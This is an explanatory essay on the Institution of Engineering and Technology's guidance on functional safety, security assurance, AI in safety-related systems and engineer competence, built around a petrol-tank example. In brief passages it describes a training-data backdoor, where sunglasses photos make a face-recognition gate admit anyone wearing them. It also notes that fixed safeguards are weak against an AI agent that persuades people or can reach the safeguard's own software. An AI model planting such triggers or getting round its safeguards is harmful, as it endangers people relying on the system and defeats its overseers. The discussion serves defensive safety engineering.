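# The Institution of Engineering and Technology on safety-critical AI and assurance

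## What the IET is and how engineers judge safety

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) is a British professional body and charity for engineers. Some of its members have spent their careers working out how to show that a machine that could kill people is safe enough to switch on. As AI has begun to enter such machines, the IET has tried to apply these engineers' methods to it. In 2024 it published guidance, arranged under ten "pillars", on using AI in safety-related systems. It also publishes a code on the competence of people who do safety work, and it sends evidence on AI regulation to Parliament, government and regulators. All of this draws on functional safety, a discipline that is older than modern AI and whose working assumptions AI challenges.

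### The institution and who speaks for it

The IET's *A history of the Institution of Engineering and Technology* traces the institution to 17 May 1871, when eight people met in Westminster and founded the Society of Telegraph Engineers. By 1889 the society had become the Institution of Electrical Engineers, which gained a charter in 1921 and registered as a charity in 1963. In March 2006 it merged with the Institution of Incorporated Engineers to form the IET. By early 2026 the IET had over 158,000 members in 148 countries, according to its *Response to the AI Healthcare Commission Consultation*.

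The IET has no legal power over AI and cannot license a model, inspect a factory or fine a company. In most British workplaces, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) handles enforcement. The IET's *Our structure* lists softer functions: awarding the title of Chartered Engineer under licence from the Engineering Council, accrediting over 1,300 undergraduate programmes and making around 30 policy submissions a year to the UK government and the EU. But rules without legal force can still become formal standards. In 1882 the telegraph engineers printed rules against fires from electric lighting. These grew into the Wiring Regulations, which became a British Standard in 1992.

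Volunteers, supported by staff, develop the IET's positions on public policy. According to the IET's *Policy Panel Members and Chairs*, a role description from May 2020, the trustees delegate authority for this work to ten policy panels. Panel members attend about four meetings a year, normally serve for three years and need not belong to the IET. The chair approves statements in agreement with the Head of Policy.

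The IET's main body on safety is the Engineering Safety Policy Panel. The IET's *Engineering safety panel* lists among its members an HSE inspector of control systems and cyber security, and Audrey Canning, co-convener of IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety. It also lists Alec Banks of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, who has helped revise British defence standards so that engineers can use machine learning in higher-integrity applications. This expertise is substantial, but only a few members have it. The listed chair specialises in fire safety in social housing, and other members know about submarines, occupational medicine or electrical wiring. A separate Digital Futures Policy Centre covers digital technology. Its chair, according to the IET's *Digital Futures Policy Centre*, is Graham Herries, an IT executive at the car-parts maker Lear. The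 IET also has 22 technical networks below the panels, in which specialists run events and draft guidance. These membership lists may be out of date, because the IET told a partner body in June 2024 that it would spend the next 18 months reviewing its structure and governance, according to UKCRC's *Minutes of the 66th meeting of the UK Computing Research Executive Committee* (2024).

That partner body, the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), is a panel of senior computing researchers, and readers can easily mistake its papers for the IET's. The IET's *UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC)* lists three parent bodies: the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing, the IET, and BCS, the chartered body for people who work in computing. That list is out of date. According to UKCRC's *Minutes of the 67th meeting of the UK Computing Research Executive Committee* (2024), the parties agreed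 in October 2024 that BCS would be the main sponsor and host, with the IET "an interested partner". By July 2026 UKCRC named only BCS and the Council as its parents.

The National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of 42 engineering organisations that includes the IET and is led by the Royal Academy of Engineering, calls for similar care. It has worked on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems since 2019, and its *Autonomous systems* (2023) reports on a workshop about how to govern them across industries. The Centre's papers do not always come from all 42 organisations. The Royal Academy of Engineering lists only itself and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers as the bodies behind the Centre's May 2026 evidence to the House of Lords on AI and personalised medicine in the NHS.

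The IET also publishes more than 100 new titles a year and the magazine *Engineering and Technology*, holds conferences on system safety and cyber security, and hosts the Turing Lecture with BCS. Speakers and journalists on these platforms speak for themselves. The IET's safety specialists took up AI fairly early. *Functional safety and artificial intelligence* (2020), an hour-long IET webinar, started from the observation that AI techniques had advanced dramatically since the last edition of IEC 61508 and were entering machine monitoring and autonomous vehicles. In April 2020, two international standards committees, one for functional safety and one for AI, had agreed to write a joint technical report on the subject. The webinar examined why that report mattered.

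### One tank, from hazard to assurance case

A storage tank is enough to explain functional safety. In *If it is not secure, it is not safe*, Mike StJohn-Green (2019) imagined a disgruntled employee causing one to overflow. The version here leaves out the employee for now and assumes the tank holds petrol. A pump fills the tank, and a control system reads a level gauge and stops the pump when the tank is full. If the gauge sticks, the pump keeps running, petrol spills over the rim and a spark can ignite the vapour.

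Engineers would call the overflow a hazard, a situation that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. To reduce the risk, engineers add a safety function. Whenever liquid reaches a second sensor near the rim, a separate valve cuts off the inflow, whatever the main control system is doing. The sensor, the valve and the logic between them form a safety-related system. Piggin and German (2017), in *IET Safety and Security Code of Practice Brief*, define this as a system whose correct operation is necessary to keep things safe "so far as reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from British safety law, under which the owner must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly. The thickness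 of the tank's steel also affects safety, but it is not part of functional safety.

Engineers then calculate how reliable the shutdown has to be. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the control system lets the tank overfill once every 10 years and that one overflow in ten kills somebody. Without the shutdown, there would be one death every 100 years. If the owner will tolerate no more than one every 50,000 years, the shutdown must cut the risk 500-fold, so it can fail at most one in every 500 times it is needed.

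IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that comes into play no more than once a year, the bands are these:

| Level | Permitted chance of failure each time the function has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

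The tank's shutdown therefore needs SIL 2. The level also determines how rigorously engineers must design and check the system. This matters most for software, because it does not wear out and engineers cannot look up its failure rate in a table of parts.

Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation is checking whether it meets its users' needs. If the specification gives the valve ten seconds to close and it closes in nine on the test bench, it passes verification. But if the pump can push through enough petrol in those nine seconds to flood the yard, the shutdown fails validation because the specification was wrong.

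The results go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tank, the top claim might be that it is safe to store petrol at this site at this filling rate. Narrower claims support the top claim, each with its own evidence. One might be that the sensor detects petrol at every temperature the site will reach. The IET and three other bodies support the ISA Working Group, a group of independent safety assessors. Its *Position statement on Security, Safety and ISA* (2015) ranks direct evidence about the system itself as the strongest, with indirect evidence and records of how the team worked as support. The assessors want the evidence to cover the whole life of the system, from the first safety requirements to disposal.

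### Why testing is not enough

When the target is modest, engineers can test it by running the shutdown repeatedly and counting the failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a function fails less than once in *n* uses, they need about 3*n* trials in a row without a failure, because a device that failed once in *n* uses would get through that many only about one time in twenty. The tank's target of one in 500 therefore requires about 1,500 trials without a failure.

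The amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. For functions that work continuously, such as parts of railway signalling, IEC 61508 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 4 the limit is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on a single unit. A change to the software would put the earlier hours in doubt, and the hours count only if test conditions resemble those in use.

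Software adds a further difficulty, as StJohn-Green explains. An engineer could once check a panel of relays by following the wires, but a modern controller has chips with millions or billions of transistors and runs programs that call on libraries other people wrote. Designers at each layer treat the layer below as a finished block and seldom know its flaws. His example is the buffer overflow, in which one program sends another more data than the receiving program has room for, neither checks the quantity, and the surplus overwrites an unrelated part of memory. Thousands of tests can miss such a flaw if none sends an overlong message, yet the fault can recur every time somebody sends one.

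StJohn-Green concludes that nobody can practically test complicated software enough to find all its flaws. Safety engineers therefore treat testing as one kind of evidence, alongside analysis of the design, review of the process and independent layers of protection. Piggin and German proposed further that designers should assume undiscovered design faults always exist, and arrange the system so that no single fault can lead to catastrophe.

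### Why an insecure system cannot be called safe

The tank calculation allowed for random failures but not for deliberate harm by someone like the disgruntled employee. According to StJohn-Green, ordinary reliability models assume that the system stays much as its designers built it, that parts fail at random and independently of one another, and that the people around it are honest. An intruder who reaches both the control system and the shutdown can keep the pump running while holding the valve open. The 500-fold reduction then no longer applies, because it depended on the control system and the shutdown failing independently.

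Engineers also can't fix the calculation by adding a term for attackers. The ISA Working Group points out that the frequency of malicious acts usually can't be estimated, and it advises assessors not to try to quantify the resulting risk. The group also holds that tampering cannot create new ways for a system to hurt people, but can only make existing ways more likely, or make credible those that engineers had dismissed as incredible. That is reasonable for the physical harm itself, since petrol burns the same way whether it is spilled by accident or on purpose. But attackers can find new ways to cause that harm. StJohn-Green notes that they can add capabilities the designers never included, such as a new program or a wireless link, so no list of possible attacks is ever complete. He cites an intrusion into a Triconex safety controller made by Schneider Electric. The attackers apparently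 made a mistake that triggered the controller's integrity check, which revealed the intrusion.

The IET responded with a Code of Practice, *Cyber Security and Safety*. Its functional safety and cyber security networks set out the idea in a 2017 brief by Piggin and German, and a draft went to public consultation in early 2020 with the support of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. NCSC's *Code of Practice for Cyber Security and Safety in Engineering* (2020) announced the finished Code on 30 October. The IET's *Balancing Safety and Cyber Security*, which introduced the draft, stated the principle that an insecure system "cannot be relied on to be safe". StJohn-Green traces the slogan to Robin Bloomfield and his team at the firm Adelard in 2013.

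Much of the problem that the IET's *Code of Practice* addresses is organisational. According to the Code, safety and security teams often sit in different parts of a company, and the only people responsible for the combined risk are managers too senior to follow the technical detail. The teams also use different terms. Piggin and German drew up a small translation table in which a security engineer's "fabrication" corresponds to a safety engineer's "erroneous data".

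Under this principle, the tank owner's hazard analysis has to include a sabotaged sensor as well as a stuck one, and the evidence may have to include penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. StJohn-Green argues that a company should reassess its security risk whenever someone discovers a relevant vulnerability, rather than wait for the next scheduled review. A new vulnerability can therefore invalidate a previously sound assurance case even if nobody has changed the tank.

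Safety and security sometimes conflict. Encrypting the link between sensor and valve keeps out forged messages, but it adds a component that can fail and disable the shutdown. A control screen that locks after three wrong passwords stops an intruder, but it also stops a flustered operator while the petrol rises. Under the Code, the business must decide such conflicts consciously. Joe Ferguson, a security consultant who summarised the Code for the rail trade, says it places responsibility at board level and favours qualitative over numerical assessment of the risk. Qualitative assessment fits the ISA Working Group's advice, but it leaves the owner with a SIL target for accidents and only a qualitative judgement for attacks.

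Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue against merging the two disciplines. They observe that unified methods have not caught on, because they simplify away real differences in process, language and outlook. They would keep the two kinds of work separate and have the teams exchange specified information at agreed points. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) tries this out in a case study that pairs IEC 61508 with Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating security. The IET's Code similarly aims for better interaction between two distinct disciplines, which seems more realistic than merging them. However, it is a code of principles, so it only partly answers StJohn-Green's 2019 complaint that engineers lacked detailed procedures for what to do differently.

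The IET has since applied this reasoning to AI. In its healthcare response, it warned that attackers could manipulate an AI system by feeding it false data. It recommended structured security assurance and continuous monitoring for drift, anomalies and unsafe behaviour throughout the system's life.

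## The 2024 guidance on using AI in safety-related systems

The IET's Engineering Safety Policy Panel began with a short 2022 paper, *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, which gave a paragraph to each of ten topics, or "pillars", that bear on the use of AI in safety-related systems and promised a fuller document. The IET published that document in 2024 as *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*. The 17 named contributors include engineers from Thales, Dyson, Arup and National Air Traffic Services, a former nuclear inspector and a former HSE inspector. Audrey Canning and Alec Banks, the panel's specialists in safety standards, also took part. The list includes nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

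The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a government research body and Banks's employer, funded the work, though the text does not represent the Ministry of Defence's views. The IET intended the guidance for non-specialist senior managers. In *Safe use of AI on the edge*, an article for IET members, Lenton reported that Banks described the guidance as neither a formal rule book nor an approved method of developing software. The contributors accept no liability for errors, and the IET warns that a company could follow the guidance and still fail to comply with the law.

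The ten pillars are hazard analysis and risk assessment; specification and architecture; data; machine learning; verification, validation and assurance; security; algorithmic behaviour; human factors; maintenance and operation; and legal and ethical considerations. The guidance starts with hazards, as IEC 61508 does, so that engineers decide what the system must prevent before anyone chooses a technology. The IET advises companies not to write the requirement around the data they happen to have. The 2022 paper started with data and put hazards eighth.

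The argument connecting the pillars is that safety engineers normally justify a system by both how they built it and how it performs in tests, but machine learning removes much of the evidence about how they built it, and tests cannot replace that evidence. The company therefore needs substitute evidence about the system's data, training and maintenance, and a conventional barrier around whatever remains uncertain. The pillars also interact. For example, engineers who delete odd data points to make a model more accurate may delete the only examples of an attack or a rare emergency.

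### Why learned behaviour breaks the usual argument

A short piece of code in the petrol tank's shutdown system closes the valve when the upper sensor gets wet. An assessor can trace the hazard to the requirement that addresses it, and then through the design to the code. If the owner replaces the sensor with a camera and a neural network trained on labelled photographs to recognise a dangerously full tank, the requirement stays the same, but no line of code corresponds to it. The network's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusted until the network's answers matched the labels.

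The IET illustrates the difficulty with a rule for traffic lights: "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light". The rule doesn't allow for a broken signal or a police officer waving the driver through. Conventional software also goes wrong if nobody anticipated these cases, but engineers can then find the rule, see what it omits and correct it. A system that learned from examples may follow rules that don't resemble how people describe the road, so engineers may be unable to tell which case is missing or why the vehicle did what it did.

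Safety requirements also cover dangerous states, which a well-run site avoids, so the tank's owner may have thousands of photographs of normal filling and none of petrol at the rim. According to the guidance, engineers must therefore work indirectly, by identifying limits the system must never cross.

Much depends on the data, and faults in the data are easy to miss. The IET repeats an anecdote about a program that was meant to recognise fish but had learned to recognise the fingers holding them. An attacker could plant pictures of people in sunglasses in the training data for a face-recognition gate, so that it later admits anyone wearing sunglasses. The IET asks engineers to consider all the inputs the software can accept, those it should receive in normal use, those it would receive if another part of the system failed, and those an attacker might send. Separate teams can handle development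 and testing to keep the test data independent. Simulated data can cover emergencies missing from the real data, but their value depends on how closely the simulation matches the world.

British regulators normally accept conformity with an established standard as evidence of safety, but the IET found no agreed body of good practice for AI. IEC 61508 does not fill the gap. Its entry on AI, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is in a list of software architecture techniques, beside other ways of making software cope with faults. The entry does not cover a neural network that performs the safety function itself. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the website of the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the entry too broadly when it tells engineers that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1.

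ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, addressed AI directly in a January 2024 technical report, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. An annex goes through the software part of IEC 61508 technique by technique and notes that the entry on fault correction is under review. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces the annex in its identical edition of the report (2024).

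The annex also shows that the techniques the standard expects engineers to use are the larger obstacle. Many, such as interface testing and impact analysis, also work for AI components. Tracing a requirement is much harder when the goal is to detect every pedestrian, because nobody can list every form a pedestrian might take (a person in a wheelchair, for example). Coding rules suit the software libraries that a neural network runs on but barely apply to the trained model, and formal proof covers only parts of the code. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical applications.

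### What to do when the standards do not fit

The IET draws on TR 5469 for a sequence of approaches, each a fallback for the one before. Engineers first apply the existing standards where possible. These cover much of an AI system, because a neural network runs on ordinary chips and libraries and works with ordinary sensors and valves. In the tank's camera system, IEC 61508 can apply to almost everything except the trained model.

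For the model, engineers identify the principle behind each requirement they cannot meet and argue in the assurance case that something else serves the same principle. The guidance borrows an example from a 2019 paper by Banks and Ashmore, who extended an aviation software standard to cover training data. They require the data to reflect the intent of the system's specification, be labelled consistently for the same kind of item, and include stressful but realistic inputs as well as routine ones. Checking a data set against this list gives an assessor useful evidence, but a model can still learn the wrong thing from data that pass every check.

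If engineers cannot make that argument, the company keeps the AI away from anything that affects safety, or constrains the AI. "AI safeguarding" is the IET's term for a protective layer, often of fixed rules, that keeps the AI within safe limits. The working group compares it to a safety jacket. On the tank, the original sensor and valve could provide this layer. The AI might choose how fast to fill the tank, but the valve would close whenever petrol reached the sensor. A person can also constrain the AI, for instance where an AI assistant may recommend safety-related work but not approve it.

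TR 5469 is stricter on this point than the IET's summary of it. Its example classification separates AI that existing standards cover, AI that needs extra methods, and AI for which nobody yet knows adequate methods. It describes a way to use AI in the last group only if the AI has no effect on the safety function. AI that only changes how often the safety function has to act still counts as having an effect.

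That condition matters for the tank. In the earlier calculation, the control system overfilled the tank once every 10 years, and the shutdown could fail at most once in 500 uses. Suppose a new AI controller fills the tank faster but overfills it once a year (these figures are also invented). To keep deaths to one every 50,000 years, the shutdown can now fail at most once in 5,000 uses, which requires SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. If the owner keeps the old shutdown, deaths become ten times as frequent, even though every rule in the protective layer still works. The IET warns that AI can increase the demands on a safety-related system. The warning deserves more prominence, because most companies will fall back on safeguarding.

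The guidance also limits learning during operation, in which an AI system keeps adjusting itself to the data it receives in use. The IET considers this incompatible with conventional functional safety standards wherever learning can affect safety, because engineers must assess, verify and validate each change before the system goes back into service. A company can still collect data in operation, train a new version offline and install it after those checks. In lower-risk uses, a separate monitoring system may learn alongside the working system, provided the monitoring system cannot influence the working one.

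Elsewhere, however, the working group compares the review of a changing AI component to a "toolbox talk", the short safety briefing that a crew holds before starting work. Such a briefing suits a change in site conditions, but a crew cannot learn from it how the software now behaves. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is stricter. To justify a system that keeps learning, a company would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour is safe, which Adelard expects to be infeasible in most cases.

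Handing control to a human also has limits. The IET says people have a fairly good record of responding to danger, but an operator who supervises a largely autonomous system gets little practice and is called on to intervene at a stressful moment. The guidance asks designers to define when control passes to the operator and to ensure that, for every foreseen failure, a human can make the system safe in time. For example, if a petrol tank will overflow in one minute and the operator needs two to work out what is happening, the handover provides no protection. Warnings should also make sense to someone who knows little about how the AI works.

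### What testing can show

The IET doubts that testing alone can show that an AI system meets the failure rates in the standards. As an illustration that is not from the guidance, suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of *r* times per hour. The chance of *T* hours without such a failure is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. So, by the same rule as for the tank's shutdown, engineers need about 3/*r* hours without a dangerous failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below *r*.

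| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units | Units needed to finish in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^-5 per hour (limit for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days | about 140 |
| Below 10^-7 per hour (limit for SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | about 14,000 |

Testing in parallel makes the lower target practical, but only if the units meet conditions that represent real use. A thousand cameras watching tanks in the same summer sunshine could all fail in snow, so their combined hours reveal little about how they would perform in winter. A single dangerous failure raises the total test time needed from about 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*.

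Updates create a harder problem, because the hours count as evidence only for the version that ran them. If a developer releases a new model every three months, engineers need about 14,000 units to demonstrate the stricter rate for each version, and they finish just as the next version is released. They could reuse earlier evidence if they could show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, but this is difficult to analyse in a neural network.

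Testing can provide more support for modest reliability targets than the guidance suggests. For functions that act only on demand, the least strict target it quotes is one failure in 10 uses. About 30 representative trials without a failure would support that claim, and about 300 would support a claim of one in 100. IEC 61508 would still require evidence about the design, but test results could be significant evidence for a camera that adds a minor extra layer of protection.

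### Errors and an assumption that has aged

The guidance contains technical slips that matter because its intended readers may not notice them. The IET writes that overfitting occurs when a model has "a surfeit of data". On the standard account, a model overfits when it is too flexible for the data it has, so it fits accidents of the sample instead of the general pattern. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through five noisy data points, but not through 5,000. More varied data therefore usually reduce overfitting. The guidance is right that adding near-identical examples of normal operation does not prepare a model for emergencies, but a manager who took "a surfeit of data" literally might cut the data set and make overfitting worse.

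An earlier chapter correctly describes overfitting as a failure to generalise and calls for training and test data to be independent. But the chapter on machine learning allows engineers to tune the model using results on the test data, after which those data no longer provide an independent check.

The guidance's assumption about what AI can do is more seriously out of date. The IET's page for the publication says that current technologies have reached only "relatively low levels of narrow AI", meaning systems that perform specific tasks. The guidance adds that a machine-learning algorithm lacks the general knowledge people use to solve problems. That is true of a network trained only on photographs of tanks, but not of the general-purpose agents of 2026, which draw on broad knowledge of engineering, law and medicine and can write and run software. Adelard's report for ONR already discusses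 language models that might summarise plant data for operators or draft safety cases.

In an undated blog post about the guidance, the IET warns that people can come to trust an AI system too much because it seems proficient at routine work. The warning still applies to agents with general knowledge. That knowledge makes an agent more useful, but an agent that knows what an experienced operator would do may still do something else, and its performance on routine work is little evidence of how often it will.

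It also makes safeguarding harder to design. The tank's boundary is easy to write because the danger depends on one measurable quantity, the level of the petrol. An agent that runs a plant's maintenance might issue work orders, change settings and advise staff. An order to open a valve could be harmless when the pipe is empty of people but lethal when somebody is working inside it. A rule that distinguishes the two cases has to account for where people are, and whoever writes it faces the red-light problem again.

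A boundary can work without anyone understanding the model. The IET recommends a mechanism that limits the AI's output because people struggle to follow its reasoning. For example, an interlock can keep a valve shut while a worker's padlock is on it, whatever command the AI agent sends and however capable it is. According to a diagram in Adelard's report, such monitoring is feasible only if engineers can define the safe operating range and can detect and act on any movement outside it. The system must also still be useful within that range, which rules out making a vehicle safe by never letting it move.

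The reply works where harm can occur only through a few physical channels that the agent cannot alter. It is weaker where the agent causes harm by persuading a person, or where it has access to the safeguard's own software. A boundary also helps little when AI writes the code for a safety function but plays no part in running it. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more such code. Conventional methods are useful again for this code, because engineers can review and test it as they would a colleague's.

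### Uptake and the missing specification

There is little evidence that regulators use the guidance. Adelard, a consultancy working for ONR, lists it among earlier work and summarises it in a few lines, noting that it advocates assurance cases. This shows that Adelard found the guidance relevant, but not that ONR has adopted its pillars, which the IET has since proposed as a basis for official guidance. Evidence of demand for such guidance is easier to find. In a comment under the IET blog post, a railway software assessor with more than 20 years' experience wrote that the standards used in the rail industry do not address AI.

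The working group expected firmer rules from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification planned for publication in 2026 that would turn TR 5469 into preliminary requirements. The project now has three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 offers guidance on the same subjects, according to a *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 gives examples, and the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that voting and comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft still needs revision and approval, so the planned date looks hard to meet. Until the requirements appear, a company that wants to argue equivalence has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough, and persuade its assessor.

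## Who is competent to build and run these systems

A company that argues its own case for an AI component depends on the people who make the argument and on the assessor who accepts or rejects it. IEC 61508 requires everyone who works on a safety-related system to be competent, meaning that they have the knowledge, skill and experience their task needs and can show it. But *Competency Based Assessment in FS* (2023), a paper on functional safety practice in Australia, points out that the standard does not specify how an employer should define or assess competence. The IET and its partners have worked on that gap since 1999.

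### From the 1999 criteria to the Code of Practice

HSE commissioned the first competence criteria. BCS and the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE), the IET's predecessor, developed them, and the IEE published them in 1999. According to the newsletter Safety Systems (2007), the IET later rewrote the criteria to fit new guidance on managing competence, which HSE, the IET and BCS had spent two years preparing. That guidance, HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), explains how an employer should run a competence scheme but deliberately sets no criteria. The rewritten criteria give examples of what a competent person should know and be able to do.

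The joint guidance is voluntary, but where HSE is the regulator, a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with British law. Inspectors may also cite it as good practice. The IET's 2024 guidance on AI does not have this status.

By 2014 the IET was considering another revision. It consulted on a redraft in the summer of 2015. The lead author, Carl Sandom, said at the time the new version would address human factors and appeal to industries in many countries (*Have your say on new IET code of practice on engineering competence*, 2015). The IET published the result, a 138-page Code of Practice, on 12 December 2016.

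### How a competence scheme works

Under the joint guidance, an employer first lists the activities in which a mistake could affect safety and groups them into roles. Each role has criteria for technical skill, behaviour and knowledge. An assessor then compares a person's evidence with the criteria and records the result, any restrictions and an expiry date. After that, managers watch for signs that the person's competence has slipped.

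HSE illustrates the comparison with an imaginary programmer, John Smith, who has designed control sequences for a car plant and is being assessed for work on emergency shutdown software at chemical sites. The assessor records that Smith can turn requirements into a sound design but has no expertise in shutdown systems. If such a shortfall is minor, the employer may let the person do a very similar job with precautions such as closer supervision. Otherwise, the person needs training and experience first.

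Certificates count as evidence, but they do not replace the employer's own assessment. The guidance tells assessors to ask, for example, whether the holder took the test right after a course, because the test may then have measured only short-term memory.

The following role is an invented illustration. Suppose the owner of the petrol tank retrains the camera's neural network every three months, and one engineer must approve each new version before it goes into service. The scheme might look like this:

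| Activity | Criterion | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Review the training data | Can identify conditions at the site that the data leave out | A past review in which she noticed that the data had no pictures of filling in snow |
| Review the tests | Can tell when developers have tuned a model on its test data | Her written critique of a real test report, which she then defends to the assessor |
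| Judge the effect of a change | Can explain which earlier evidence still applies to the new version | An analysis she carried out under supervision |
| Withhold approval | Will refuse a doubtful model when the site is waiting for it | A record of a refusal, or accounts from colleagues |

A master's degree in machine learning would help with the first two rows but would be weak evidence for the last. The assessor might approve her for this camera at this site for two years and require a second reviewer whenever the developers change the network's design.

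Monitoring her would be harder, because she approves four models a year and most of them will be sound. An engineer who approved everything unread could have the same record as a careful one. The owner could occasionally submit a model with a known fault and see whether she catches it. HSE warns that experienced people can again become unaware of their limits, either because the technology has changed or because routine work has led to bad habits. Both could happen to her. The guidance also requires employers to let staff refuse work that nobody has assessed them as competent to do.

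### Guidelines or accreditation

In July 2014, Sandom (2014) asked a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread titled *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, whether the profession needed competence guidelines and whether the IET's should change. Rae (2014), of the University of York, replied that guidelines without a proper scheme behind them would always be too vague. Rae said employers needed to know whether a person could do a task, and engineers needed a way to prove it that the next employer would accept. Rae pointed to the accreditation scheme of the Safety and Reliability Society, another professional body, and argued that the IET should revise its guidelines only if it was willing to take part in accreditation.

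The IET's criteria set out three levels of competence, which the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) summarises. A supervised practitioner knows enough to work under someone else, a practitioner can work alone, and an expert understands why systems have failed and can handle novel situations. Rae's main technical objection was that these levels confuse separate abilities, because someone who can carry out an analysis may be unable to teach it, review it or buy it sensibly from a contractor.

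Sandom answered that no single organisation should become the arbiter of safety competence, because that would turn safety engineering into a "closed shop". He said employers were responsible for the competence of their own staff, and guidelines gave them a starting point. Rae agreed that there should be no single arbiter, but thought there were many options between a closed shop and generic advice. He wanted a standard list of well-defined competencies, which employers could combine as they liked. Without one, a company might certify an engineer as a "practitioner" in fault tree analysis, a method of tracing how failures combine, while another company asked for someone who could explain the method's weaknesses, and neither could tell whether the engineer fitted the job. He also complained that people often could not qualify for a level without already doing work that required it.

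The joint guidance recommends supervised work, which partly answers that last complaint. But this requires someone who is already competent to supervise. In a new field such as approving retrained models, a company may have no such person, which makes the circle Rae described harder to break.

Other engineers gave more practical reasons to want some document. Ellims (2014) called the criteria flawed but useful, partly because they showed managers at start-ups that safety work might need particular skills. A contributor posting as tracyinoz (2014) compared two projects. On one, a panel scored each person against the project's own technical needs, and the regulator asked for separate evidence of competence in designing overhead electrical equipment and in testing it. On the other, the safety case stated only that CVs were available on request. The contrast supports Sandom's case for guidance,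 but it also shows how little evidence of competence an employer can provide when nobody outside the organisation checks.

The 2016 Code remained guidance for employers. The last of its four steps compares a person's profile with the profile an activity needs, which is close to Rae's task-by-task view, although the IET still advertises "clear levels of expertise". The 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes the standard, reports in its *Competence Guidelines* that many people found the Code daunting, and it advises readers to take the parts they need. The IET published a gentler introduction, *Guidance Framework for Competence Management*, in 2022. The Australian firm I&E Systems, however, has used the IET's guidelines since 2004, and *Competency Based Assessment in FS* describes them as easy to apply.

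### What AI adds to the problem

The IET's 2024 guidance keeps the existing competence requirements and adds an understanding of AI's limits. It says that safety engineers and AI specialists have rarely worked in each other's fields. A data scientist may not realise that a badly tuned algorithm can overload a separate safety system, and a safety engineer may not know how a model fails when its inputs drift from the training data. The IET therefore suggests including a data scientist in the hazard analysis. It also warns that people in old disciplines have absorbed the lessons of past accidents so deeply that they may no longer state them, so newcomers will not learn them by reading the rules.

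Operators must know where a system has worked, where it is known to fail and where nobody has tried it. Some will need to understand the assurance case and the assumptions behind the model, but a safety manual that lists the limits on use may be enough for others.

The guidance also raises the possibility of testing the AI itself. If a digital assistant does a job for which a person would have to pass a competence test, the company could regularly test the assistant against criteria such as accuracy and precision. The idea is sensible, but those two measures could mislead. Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 work permits, ten of them dangerous, and flags only one, correctly. It has classified 991 permits correctly, so its accuracy is 99.1 per cent. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, is 100 per cent. Yet it has missed nine of the ten dangerous permits. A safety test would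 have to measure the share of dangerous cases that the assistant catches.

Testing the assistant at regular intervals is not enough, because an update can change it overnight. HSE's account of human competence also includes a willingness to point out one's own limitations. A company would need to test for that separately, by giving the assistant permits it cannot judge from the information it has and checking whether it refers them to a person.

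### When an employer asks for too much

Suppose the tank owner asks the engineer who approves camera models to approve an AI agent that will run the whole site's maintenance. If she is a member of the IET, its *Rules of Conduct* (2024), in force since 29 July 2024, forbid her to take on work she is not reasonably competent to do. If she manages others, she must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that they are competent.

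If she advises against using the agent and her manager overrules her, she must take all reasonable steps to make sure the manager knows of the danger. In appropriate cases she must also inform the manager's employer. Under the *Rules of Conduct*, she should report suspected dangers to her own employer, and other members must support colleagues who raise concerns in good faith. The rules also require her to take reasonable care to limit any danger to life from her work. The IET can suspend or expel a member who breaks them.

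These duties mostly direct members to their employer. The rules do not expressly require members to go to a regulator, and they forbid disclosing an employer's confidential information "without proper authority". The rules also bind only members, so a data scientist on the same project may have no duties to the IET.

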